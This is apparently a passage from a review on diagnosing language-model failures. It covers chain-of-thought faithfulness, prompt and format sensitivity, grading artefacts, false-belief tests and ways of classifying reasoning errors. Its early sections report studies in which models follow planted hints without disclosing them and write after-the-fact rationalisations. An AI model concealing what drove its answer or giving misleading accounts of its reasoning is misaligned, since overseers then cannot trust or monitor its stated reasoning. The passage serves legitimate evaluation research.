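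Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because any short account of a complicated computation has to leave things out. They took chains that were influenced by a hint but didn't mention it, and attached them to the original question without the hint. In many settings, this still made the hinted answer more likely, so the chain had carried part of the hint's influence rather than only justifying the answer afterwards. They also sampled many chains per question. When the hint cited a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 chains from Gemma-3-4B mentioned it was close to 90%. When the hint was in metadata or visual markers, extra samples made little difference in the smaller models.

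They acknowledge a weakness in their evidence. The model they used to detect whether a chain mentioned the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. They reran two of their other tests on chains with no hint-related words and reached the same conclusions. Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss these chains as irrelevant to the answer. But it doesn't help much with diagnosis, because a chain that passes on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint still doesn't show why the model went wrong.

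### Unfaithful reasoning without hints

Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether this also happens with ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that compare two things in opposite directions, so the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. They asked 15 models each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on that type of comparison, and its errors went in that direction.

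In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly reasoned that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere, and answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. It gave that wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts. An evaluator who read only the second chain of thought might diagnose a conceptual gap about direction, but the model used the concept correctly in the first.

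The rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.37%. These rates are far lower than those in the hint studies, but the two aren't directly comparable. The hint studies count only answers that a hint changed, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues count all pairs, including the many that a model gets right.

The wording of a question may also affect which facts a model recalls, and this could produce the same pattern without any rationalisation. In the typical model with enough cases to analyse, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts but no change of argument. In another 18%, the model changed its argument but kept its facts consistent, which differences in recall can't explain.

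### When the model needs the written steps

A strong counterargument is that a model that can't solve a problem in one pass has to do some of the work in writing, so the text is part of the computation. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and tested it by giving hints to Google's Gemini models. Some hints stated a wrong answer, while others gave a rule that the model had to work through to find the hinted answer. The models often followed the simple hints without disclosing it, but they rarely followed the complex ones, and often disclosed it when they did.

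In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the test on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With simple hints, GPT-5.5 gave the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer with no hint. With complex hints, the excess was only 5 points, and most of the other models also fell close to their no-hint rates. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but its output almost always acknowledged this. A model may ignore a complex hint because it can't work the hint out, or because reasoning in writing makes it less likely to use a hint it could work out. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

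Experiments comparing easy and hard questions also bear on the reply. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict its eventual answer. They compared the probes with another language model that could read only the chain so far. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probes could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B long before the text revealed them. On the harder GPQA questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and internal activity became informative at almost the same pace. The contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker in GPT-OSS.

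Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into correct chains, as Yee and colleagues had done. In Gemma-2-9B, the errors led to wrong answers 3.9% of the time on grade-school maths, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kinds of error differed between the datasets, but the contrast grew when the comparison was limited to numerical errors in grade-school maths and hard arithmetic. This shows that the text constrains the answer more on hard tasks, but not that the text matches the model's internal computation. The model may also be worse at detecting planted errors on hard tasks.

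Together, these experiments give good reason to trust chains more on problems that the model can't solve without them. Which problems those are depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues found that most of their models needed written steps for multi-digit multiplication, but Claude Opus 4.8 barely did. Many tests of a single concept are also short. A capable model might solve the marble problem without written steps, and its chain would then be less trustworthy than one for a long calculation.

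### What a chain can contribute to a diagnosis

When the written reasoning contains a conceptual mistake, an evaluator can test whether the model understands that concept. Arcuschin and colleagues give an example from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, found that it failed, and concluded that no solution exists for any n of 2 or more. Its final answer, n = 1, is correct. Judging by the text, the model seems not to understand that one failed example can't prove a general claim. But when the researchers showed it that step in a separate conversation, it called the step invalid. The model could recognise the error, so the written reasoning alone would have supported the wrong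 diagnosis.

For the marble problem, the evaluator could ask in a new conversation whether the two draws are independent, or pose the same problem with raffle tickets. The evaluator could also edit the suspect sentence and let the model continue, but Barez and colleagues warn that an edited chain may be unlike anything the model would write, and the answer may change for that reason alone.

Written reasoning with no visible errors doesn't prove understanding either. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up the approximate sum of such numbers. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A model can learn to describe a method that it doesn't use itself. Arcuschin and colleagues recommend using chains of thought more to spot unreliable answers than to certify good ones.

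Evaluators can't always read the chain of thought, because some providers return only a summary of it, or nothing. Young's results suggest that this can hide a hint's influence. In a keyword search of cases where a hint had changed the answer, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final replies did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Keyword matching is crude, and a summary may keep more than a final reply does. Without the raw reasoning, an evaluator can still test the model by reversing a question or removing a hint, since those tests need only the answers.

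## How much failure comes from how a question is asked and scored?

Even a test that needs only a model's answers can go wrong at every step from writing the prompt to marking the reply. If the marble problem says only that someone draws two marbles, the model may assume that the first one goes back in the bag. Labels, line breaks and spacing may affect the answer although they carry no meaning. If the evaluator lists four options, the model may favour a particular letter or position. The prompt may forbid written steps, or a token limit may cut them off. The program that extracts the answer from the reply may pick out the wrong part, as Kurtulush's did. A grader that accepts only "3/10" will reject "0.3" and "30%".

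An evaluator can estimate how much all this matters by asking the same questions in several ways that mean the same thing.

### The spread across equivalent prompts

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, did this with formatting alone. They changed capital letters, spacing, the punctuation after labels such as "Answer", and the letters or numerals that mark the options. The wording and the solved examples stayed the same. They then calculated the spread, which is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst:

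spread = maxᵢ m(pᵢ, D) − minᵢ m(pᵢ, D)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the formats, D is the set of questions and m is the accuracy. A model that scores 70% with its best format and 55% with its worst has a spread of 15 points.

The researchers tested ten formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using older models such as Meta's Llama 2. The median spread in scores across formats was 7.5 points, and the largest, for Llama-2-13B, was 76. Larger models, more solved examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect. Testing more formats could only widen these spreads, so the figures are minimums.

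Formatting could also change which model scored higher. When Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a different format about 14% of the time.

Sclar and colleagues mostly took the valid option with the highest probability as the model's answer. This avoids errors in extracting an answer from generated text, but the ranking may be unreliable if the model would not have replied with a bare option. For example, a model about to write "The answer is B" may give "A" and "B" similarly tiny probabilities as the first word of its reply.

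### How much of the variation comes from grading

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested whether such variation comes from the models or from the scoring. They ran four small open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three closed ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks: three multiple-choice science tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond); NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories; MATH; and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For each benchmark, they had GPT-4o rephrase the original prompt into 12 templates that varied the instructions, the option labels and the way they asked for a reply.

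They compared conventional scoring with scoring by a language model. The conventional methods ranked the options by probability on the multiple-choice tests, and matched the reply against the answer key on NarrativeQA and MATH. SimpleQA had no conventional scorer. In the alternative method, Gemini 2.0 Flash received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply, and judged whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

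On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point and the average was about 90%. The ranking of the models also varied less between templates. The table gives the average correlation between rankings from different templates, where 1 means the order was always the same. The last column comes from a separate check in which people marked one model's replies to 50 questions per benchmark.

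| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, conventional scoring | Ranking agreement, judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none | 0.81 | 88% |

Rule-based grading did as well as the judge on MATH, where the program simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equal. So the problem is rigid rules, which a good rule-based grader can avoid.

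On the multiple-choice tests, however, Hua and colleagues changed both how answers were scored and whether the model wrote a reply. The earlier method only ranked the options by probability, while the judge scores a written reply, which may include some working. Part of the new stability may therefore come from letting the model write its answer. Either way, a score of 25% under one template was very poor evidence of how much science Gemma-2 knew.

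The human check also shows that some sensitivity is real. Across all six benchmarks, 73% of questions got the same mark under every template, which Hua and colleagues present as evidence of stability. On the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. People did the marking and the models always chose their most probable next token, so neither rigid grading nor random sampling can explain this. On GPQA the share was almost half, perhaps because Gemma-2 had to guess at many of its hard questions. As with Qwen-7B's unchanged score on ARC, a steady average can hide such changes. The average may be good enough for comparing models, but someone who wants to know why a model got one question wrong should first check whether it still gets it wrong when the prompt changes.

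### Rewording and lenient grading in medicine

Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, argues that sensitivity to wording is a serious danger in medicine. The study tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 medical exam questions from MedMCQA, either replacing medical terms with synonyms or rearranging the sentences. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to 93–95% when the sentences changed.

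This is weak evidence. The models are old, and a valid response isn't necessarily correct, although the paper's conclusion describes these figures as accuracy. Some of the replacements also change the question, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope". An earlier result by Guan and colleagues, which Alkaeed cites, is easier to interpret. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 2.8% when they changed the order of the answer options.

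The study is more useful as a warning about lenient grading. It scored replies partly by how similar they were to the correct answer. In one example, a model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but switched to pulmonary oedema when the sentences changed. The wrong diagnosis still got similarity scores of 0.67 and 0.62, which the paper's scale classes as "mild sensitivity". Alkaeed acknowledges that such measures can miss a negation or the stage of a disease, and so make a model look robust when it has misunderstood something important.

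A judge given the correct answer should do better than a similarity score, and the judge that Hua and colleagues used agreed closely with people. But it mostly checked short answers against a key. If a model gave the chance of two red marbles as "roughly a third", a generous judge might accept this as close to 3/10 and miss a mistake about dependence. Before relying on a judge, an evaluator should have people mark a sample of the same kind of replies.

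### Template echo and exhausted token budgets

A low score can also combine failures that need different remedies. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 10,000 maths problems, using a prompt from an earlier paper. The prompt told the model to output only the final answer, inside a box, and showed a box containing the placeholder "ANSWER". The model had 50 tokens for its reply.

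In 43.8% of its replies, Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder into the box instead of giving an answer, a failure that Westerhoff and colleagues call template echo. Other models started to reason in prose and ran out of tokens before they wrote a box. The two failures can produce similar scores. Qwen3-8B got 22.1% of the problems right and Qwen2.5-7B got 22.7%, but Qwen2.5-7B never echoed the template, and 42.6% of its replies had no box.

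The researchers then added one solved example to the prompt, "What is 1+1?", with the answer 2 in the box. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose to 33.7% and Qwen2.5-7B's to 37.0%. Qwen2.5-3B, which had almost never boxed an answer, went from 0.1% to 22.6%. Llama-3.2-3B had rarely made either mistake, and its score barely changed. An example this trivial can't have taught the models any mathematics, so the failures it removed were prompting artefacts.

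A model may still get many of the affected questions wrong after an artefact is removed. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by only 11.6 points, although 43.8% of its replies had echoed the template. It probably still got most of those problems wrong, at least when it had to answer without showing its working. An evaluator could now start to diagnose these failures, which the artefact had hidden.

The example only partly helped Qwen3-32B, which still left out the box in 38.6% of replies. On a test set from the hardest fifth of the problems, its accuracy rose from 5.6% with 50 tokens to 15.4% with 512 and 37.0% with 1,024. On the next-hardest fifth, it rose from 16.6% with 50 tokens to 70.6% with 1,024. Even with 1,024 tokens, more than a third of its replies to the hardest problems had no box, so 37.0% may still underestimate what it can do.

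Such artefacts can also make a new method look better than it is. The original prompt came from Li and colleagues (2026), who reported that models did better at maths when a small added network chose which layers to skip or repeat for each question. When Westerhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with that prompt, the network improved results only by repairing the format of the answers.

### Strict output formats

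Software that uses a language model often needs the model's replies in JSON, a format that puts each piece of information in a labelled field. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with JSON and two similar formats. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76.0% in free text and 49.3% when the prompt specified which JSON fields to fill in. The parser failed on only about 0.1% of its JSON replies, so parsing errors can't explain the drop. Claude 3 Haiku fell further, from 86.5% to 23.4%, but the parser failed on about 60% of its JSON replies, so much of that drop may be a scoring artefact.

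The order of the fields in a model's reply can matter a great deal. Tam and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to join the last letters of several words and to return a reasoning field and an answer field. They used JSON mode, a setting that forces the output to be valid JSON. The model put the answer first in every reply, so the reasoning that followed could not affect it. An evaluator who checked only that both fields were present might mistake this test of direct answers for a test of chain of thought.

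Strict formats sometimes helped. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode at choosing one of 49 possible diagnoses, and Tam and colleagues suggest that narrowing the possible replies reduced mistakes in choosing an answer. OpenAI later added a stricter feature that guarantees replies follow the developer's layout. With it, GPT-4o-mini scored 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% in free text, and 86.1% on the last-letter task, compared with 83.1%. Neither difference is larger than the variation between prompts, so strict formatting need not do much harm.

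An easy repair test for format is to let the model answer in free text, then ask it to convert the reply to the required format. For most of the models Tam and colleagues tested, this gave nearly the same scores as free text alone.

### Measuring probabilities instead of asking for a judgement

Asking the model for a judgement can add a further obstacle. An evaluator with access to a model's probabilities can check directly whether it gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". Alternatively, the evaluator can show the model both sentences, ask which is better English, and have it reply with 1 or 2. This second method also tests grammar, but the model must also interpret the question, compare the sentences and match its choice to the right number.

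Hu and Levy compared prompting with direct measurement of a model's probabilities. They tested six models, from a small version of Google's Flan-T5 to GPT-3.5, on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. Prompted judgements of grammar were better when the prompt presented a pair of sentences together than when it presented each one alone. Prompted results agreed less with the direct measurements as the task and the prompt moved further from predicting the next word.

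They conclude that a failure on such a prompt can't establish that a model lacks a grammatical rule. Other researchers had made stronger claims from prompts. Dentella and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-3 to judge sentences with uncommon constructions and inferred "a critical lack of understanding". Comparing probabilities directly would have been a fairer test, but researchers can't get the necessary probabilities from many commercial models.

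Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether auxiliary task demands hurt weaker models more. They gave 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters two versions of each test and calculated the demand gap, which is how much better a model does on the less demanding version.

| Ability | More demanding version | Less demanding version | Gap as models get larger |
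|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Write the digits that complete a pattern | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Shrinks |
| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer to a trick question | Compare the probabilities of the correct and the tempting answer | Tends to shrink, but not significantly |
| Word prediction | Ask which word comes next | Measure the probability of the correct word | Shrinks |
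| Grammar | Ask which sentence is better | Compare the probabilities of the sentences | Shrinks |

The pattern did not hold for every model family. The gap stayed roughly flat in the Pythia models on both reasoning tests and on grammar, and in the OLMo models on grammar. Hu and Frank suggest that Pythia may differ because it was trained on much less data. They also tested OLMo 7B on analogies and word prediction at ten points during training, and both abilities appeared earlier on the less demanding versions of the tests.

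Guessing makes the two reasoning results harder to interpret. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. A model that can't solve this has an even chance of preferring $1.50 when the evaluator compares only those two answers, but would hardly ever write $1.50 by luck. Small models could therefore show a large gap between the two scores without having any hidden ability. The grammar results don't have this problem, because guessing would give 50% in both versions. Word prediction doesn't have it either, because it uses the probability of the correct word and offers no options. Those two tests are therefore better evidence that extra demands hide what small models can do.

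### False beliefs and the word "thinks"

Measuring probabilities doesn't remove the influence of wording. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) uses the false-belief test, which psychologists developed to test whether children understand that someone can hold a false belief. A character puts an object in one place, and a second character moves it. The first character is away during the move in the false-belief version and sees it in the true-belief version. The question is where the first character believes the object is.

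Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models on 12 such stories, each in 16 versions, for a total of 192 items. Some versions ended with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the wine is in the", and others with one such as "John goes to get the wine from the". The researchers compared the probabilities of the two locations as the next word. They also varied the order in which the story mentioned the locations, so a model could not do well just by choosing the first or the last.

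Both endings test the same understanding, but the models responded to them differently. After its initial training, OLMo 2 13B got 94% of the false-belief items right with "thinks" and 54% with "goes". On true beliefs, it got 19% with "thinks" and 90% with "goes". An evaluator who used only false beliefs and "thinks" would conclude that the model understands belief very well, while one who used only true beliefs and "thinks" might conclude that it can't predict where someone will look for an object they saw being moved. A model that tends to complete "thinks" with the old location, whatever the character saw, would produce both "thinks" scores.

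A plausible explanation for this tendency is that models learn from ordinary text that "thinks" signals a mismatch with the facts, because speakers often use "thinks" when a belief is wrong or uncertain and "knows" when it is right. To test this, the researchers calculated how OLMo 2 7B's internal activity differed between the two endings, then added or subtracted that difference while the model read other stories. Adding it to "goes" items raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones, as the explanation predicts. According to Kouwenhoven and colleagues, Trott and colleagues (2026) found that verbs like "thinks" affect human answers in similar ways.

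Larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, so a test made up only of false beliefs would show steady progress with size. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) summarises a study of 41 open-weight models in which Trott and colleagues found that sensitivity to what a character knows increases with size. But a bias towards one kind of answer can grow at the same time. To guard against this, Kouwenhoven and colleagues also scored the OLMo 2 models more strictly, giving credit only if the model was right with both endings.

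In their sample, training for reasoning strengthened the influence of wording. But they measured only the next word, so the reasoning models could not write out any reasoning. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that when reasoning models can do so, they perform much better on tests of this kind than models did a few years ago. They were close to perfect on a set of stories that included sarcasm and double bluffs. High scores on the best-known false-belief story may partly reflect how widely people have written about it, according to the paper.

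Recent models can still be sensitive to how an evaluator asks a question. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) reports such an effect in six GPT models and Qwen3.8-27B, all at a medium reasoning setting, but did not detect it in grok-4.6 or Muse Glimmer-30B. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a prompt that works for one current model is harmless for another.

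### What stability across prompts can show

If a model answers 9/25 to the marble problem under 12 different wordings, and a person has checked the scoring, the wording is unlikely to be the cause. The repeated 9/25 also suggests that the model consistently treats the draws as independent, whereas varying wrong answers would fit guessing or slips better.

Even so, consistent failure is evidence of a conceptual gap only if the prompts differ in whatever might be causing the failure. If all 12 wordings share a 50-token limit and the model needs 1,000 tokens, it will fail under every wording. A set of true-belief questions could vary the names, objects and instructions and still produce the same error each time, because every question contains the word "thinks". So the evaluator should vary the length limit, the output format and any key word the questions share, as well as the phrasing.

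When a model gets the answer right under some equivalent prompts and wrong under others, it may have the concept and apply it unreliably, or it may be guessing. On a question with four options, a model that guessed independently each time would be right at least once in 12 attempts about 97% of the time, so a single success is weak evidence that the model has the concept. A success is stronger evidence when the model has to write the answer itself, because a guess is unlikely to produce an answer such as 3/10.

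## How are reasoning errors sorted into conceptual and other kinds?

Once an evaluator has ruled out the wording and the grader as causes of a wrong answer, the model's written working may help to explain it. In the marble problem, an evaluator might label 3/5 × 3/5 = 9/25 a conceptual error and 3/5 × 2/4 = 9/25 a slip. Researchers often label dozens or hundreds of wrong answers this way to find which kinds of error a model makes most.

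In a careful study, researchers first collect answers marked wrong and discard any that are actually right. A reader then reads each piece of working from the start to find the first faulty step, since later steps may be wrong only because of it. The reader assigns that step to a category, using written definitions. At least one other person labels the same answers independently, and the researchers measure how well the labels agree. The procedure assumes that the working reflects how the model reached its answer, which is not always true.

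### Measuring agreement between readers

The simplest measure is the percentage of answers to which two readers give the same label. But if both readers call nearly everything a slip, they will agree most of the time even if they are guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the proportion of answers on which the readers agree, and Pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

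Suppose two readers each label 80 of 100 wrong answers as slips and 20 as conceptual errors, and they agree on 90 answers. By chance, they would both choose "slip" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both choose "conceptual" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69.

Fleiss' kappa extends this to three or more readers by counting the pairs of readers who agree. Either kappa can be low despite almost complete agreement if one label is much more common than the others. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) had three experts in electrical engineering decide whether to approve each of 30 problem templates. Of their 90 decisions, 85 were approvals. Pairs of experts agreed 93.3% of the time on average, but chance alone would have produced 89.5% agreement, so kappa was only 0.365.

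A high kappa shows that the readers apply the definitions the same way, but they could all be wrong about the cause of an error. Three readers might label the answer 9/25 a conceptual error when the model had only overlooked the words "without putting the first one back".

### Choosing the categories

Wei and colleagues sorted errors by what it would take to correct the working. They read 50 wrong answers to GSM8K problems from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. In 8% of them, only the arithmetic was wrong. For example, the model calculated the thorns on three rose bushes, with 25 roses each and 8 thorns per rose, as 3 × 25 × 8 = 300 instead of 600. In another 16%, the model put a wrong number into an otherwise sound calculation, and in 22% it left out one step. One problem asked how many instructions two recipes have in total, if one has 20 and the other has twice as many.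 The model found 40 for the longer recipe but didn't add the 20 from the shorter one. The remaining 54% of answers had major errors in understanding or coherence.

These major errors seem the most likely to reflect missing concepts, but they can have several causes. In a similar analysis of another Google model, PaLM 62B, one problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire. The model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. Wei and colleagues classed this as an error of semantic understanding. The model may have lacked the concept of converting feet to inches, or the link between cutting a wire into equal pieces and division. It may also have had both but multiplied the two numbers in the question without using either. The larger PaLM 540B converted the length to 48 inches and got the right answer, 8. It also fixed many errors of another kind, in which PaLM 62B had left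 out a step.

More recent schemes have finer categories. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, read 583 wrong answers that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave to problems from the MATH benchmark, after excluding problems on which the model ran out of tokens before answering. They defined 21 classes of error in five groups, and some answers contained errors from more than one class.

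| Group | Errors | Most common class in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and reasoning | 230 | Applying an inappropriate theorem (77) |
| Understanding the problem | 185 | Misreading a figure, table or graph (69) |
| Arithmetic and algebra | 135 | Wrong numerical calculation (61) |
| Knowledge of mathematical concepts | 32 | Misremembering a theorem or formula (19) |
| Other | 52 | Giving a final answer that differs from the one derived (37) |

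Going by the group names, 5% of the errors were conceptual, but the share rises to 17% if it includes the most common class, applying an inappropriate theorem, which is in the logic group. This class includes cases where the model used a theorem whose conditions weren't met. Multiplying 3/5 by 3/5 for dependent draws is a mistake of this kind, and many teachers would call it conceptual.

Some of the other error classes have little to do with mathematical ability. Llama 3.3 can't take images, so a problem with a figure also tests whether it can reconstruct the figure from text, which is an auxiliary demand. The "other" group includes 15 cases where the model's answer was right or the answer key was wrong, even though Yoshida and colleagues had already used a second model and manual checks to remove such cases.

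*Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (Yang and Li, 2026) uses a scheme that other researchers developed to classify programming students' mistakes. The scheme distinguishes between slips, gaps in knowledge and false beliefs, which is close to the distinction an evaluator needs. However, an error from any of its five classes could produce the working 3/5 × 3/5 = 9/25.

| Class | Definition | How it could produce 9/25 |
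|---|---|---|
| Slip | An arithmetic or copying mistake in otherwise correct working | The model copies 3/5 twice |
| Knowledge gap | A missing definition, term or formula | The model lacks the rule for dependent events |
| Misconception | A faulty mental model, or an absent concept | The model treats all draws as independent |
| Wrong choice | The wrong type of problem or procedure | The model takes this for a problem in which the marble goes back |
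| Structural blindness | Failure to distinguish the parts of a problem and how they interact | The model misses that the first draw changes the bag |

The definitions also overlap, since an absent concept counts as a misconception but a missing definition counts as a knowledge gap. Yang and Li use the scheme to have models write wrong answers of a requested kind, which teachers could use as practice material. In early trials, they used a separate model for each error class and showed it only that class. The answers often belonged to a neighbouring class instead, and misconceptions and wrong choices were especially likely to be mixed up.

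Dziri and colleagues, in *Faith and Fate* (2023), sort errors by where they arise. They break a problem into a network of small calculations, each of which takes the results of earlier ones as its inputs. A local error is a wrong result from correct inputs, while a propagated error comes from a correct calculation on wrong inputs. If a model wrongly gives the chance of a second red marble as 3/5, that is a local error, and the 9/25 that follows is a propagated error because 3/5 × 3/5 is 9/25. A program that has the correct value for every step can make this distinction without a human reader, but it can't determine whether the model wrote 3/5 because of a missing concept or a slip.

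### Expert readings of engineering mistakes

EngTrace supplies those correct values for problems in chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each of its 150 templates is a short program that picks realistic quantities, writes a problem and calculates the answer and every intermediate result. Three experts in the relevant branch checked each template, solving one of its problems by hand before seeing the solution. Gull and colleagues revised the templates until all three approved.

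In one template, a mass is attached to two springs, in series or in parallel, and the model must find the natural frequency. Suppose the springs are in series, with stiffnesses of 3,000 and 6,000 newtons per metre. Their combined stiffness is (3,000 × 6,000) / (3,000 + 6,000) = 2,000, so a 20-kilogram mass has a natural frequency of √(2,000/20) = 10 radians per second. A model that adds the stiffnesses, as if the springs were in parallel, gets about 21 and has used the wrong formula. If it sets up the right fraction but works it out as 2,500, it has made a calculation error.

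Gull and colleagues tested 11 models on 15 versions of each template. Average scores ranged from 80.8% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to 98.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Three experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four of the models. They checked for six kinds of error in a fixed order and chose the first that applied: an invented value or equation, a wrong setup, a wrong formula or principle, a unit error, a sign error, or a calculation error. Gull and colleagues count the first three as conceptual. Agreement among the experts, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.912. The table gives the label that most of the experts chose for each answer.

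| Model | Answers read | Calculation | Conceptual | Sign | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39 | 29 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 39 | 28 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 4 |

Calculation errors were more than twice as common as conceptual ones overall, but the two were equally common in gpt-oss-20b, the weakest of the 11 models. Seven of the answers had no error, so either the automatic grader had mistakenly marked them incorrect or the question allowed them as answers.

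Conceptual errors made up 8% of the experts' individual labels on easy problems, 33% on intermediate problems and 34% on advanced ones. The 8% figure is rough because only 26 of the answers were to easy problems.

These numbers describe the sampled answers and don't measure how often each model makes each kind of error. The researchers read at most 40 answers per model, although some models made far more mistakes than others. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma answered these problems with reasoning turned off, so their calculation errors are weak evidence of how well they calculate with reasoning on.

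The scores across versions of the same template give further evidence against widespread conceptual gaps. For 58 of the templates, all 15 versions need the same derivation. A model that lacked a concept the derivation needs should fail all 15, because it is unlikely to guess the right number. Each model failed all 15 versions of at most four of these templates. Models often got only some versions right, especially the two weakest models. The four weakest models' wrong answers also contained 46% to 59% of the correct intermediate results, compared with at most 17.5% by coincidence.

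Some of the lost points came from an output limit of 32,768 tokens rather than from errors in the working. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached this limit on 99 problems without returning anything and scored zero on each. The model came seventh overall, but first when Gull and colleagues counted only responses that stated an answer. Its score was 12 points lower on advanced problems than on easy ones, but this gap disappeared when they left out responses with no readable answer. From the scores alone, an evaluator might have concluded that GLM-5.3 lacked some advanced concepts.

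### What can distort the labels

Many wrong answers contain more than one error, so the counts depend on which error takes priority. In EngTrace, an answer with both a wrong formula and an arithmetic mistake counts only as a wrong formula. This rule makes conceptual errors look more common relative to calculation errors, so it can't explain why calculation errors were more common in the results. Such rules can have a large effect. Of the wrong answers that Wei and colleagues read, 34% had arithmetic errors alongside other mistakes. Putting every answer with an arithmetic error in that category would have raised its share of the sample from 8% to 42%.

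A broad category can also hide conceptual errors. EngTrace counts algebra mistakes as calculation errors. A model that expands (a + b)² as a² + b² may have left out a term by accident, or it may lack the concept of how multiplication works with brackets.

Errors that follow from earlier ones are a further complication. Jin and colleagues, who studied games with hidden rules, describe how an error carries over from one step to the next:

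eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ

Here eₖ is how far the model is from the right answer after step k, γₖ (from 0 to 1) is how much that step changes the working answer, αₖ (from −1 to 1) is how relevant the step's sub-problem is, and εₖ is random error in solving it. If γ is 0.5 and α is 1, each step removes half of the earlier error. If α is 0, the step removes none of it, and if α is negative, the error grows. Choosing an irrelevant sub-problem is closer to a conceptual error, and random error is closer to a slip, but both add to the same total, so a reader can't tell them apart by how wrong the final answer is. The equation is also a simplification, because errors in real working don't always fade gradually, and a wrong 3/5, for example, stays wrong until the model corrects it.

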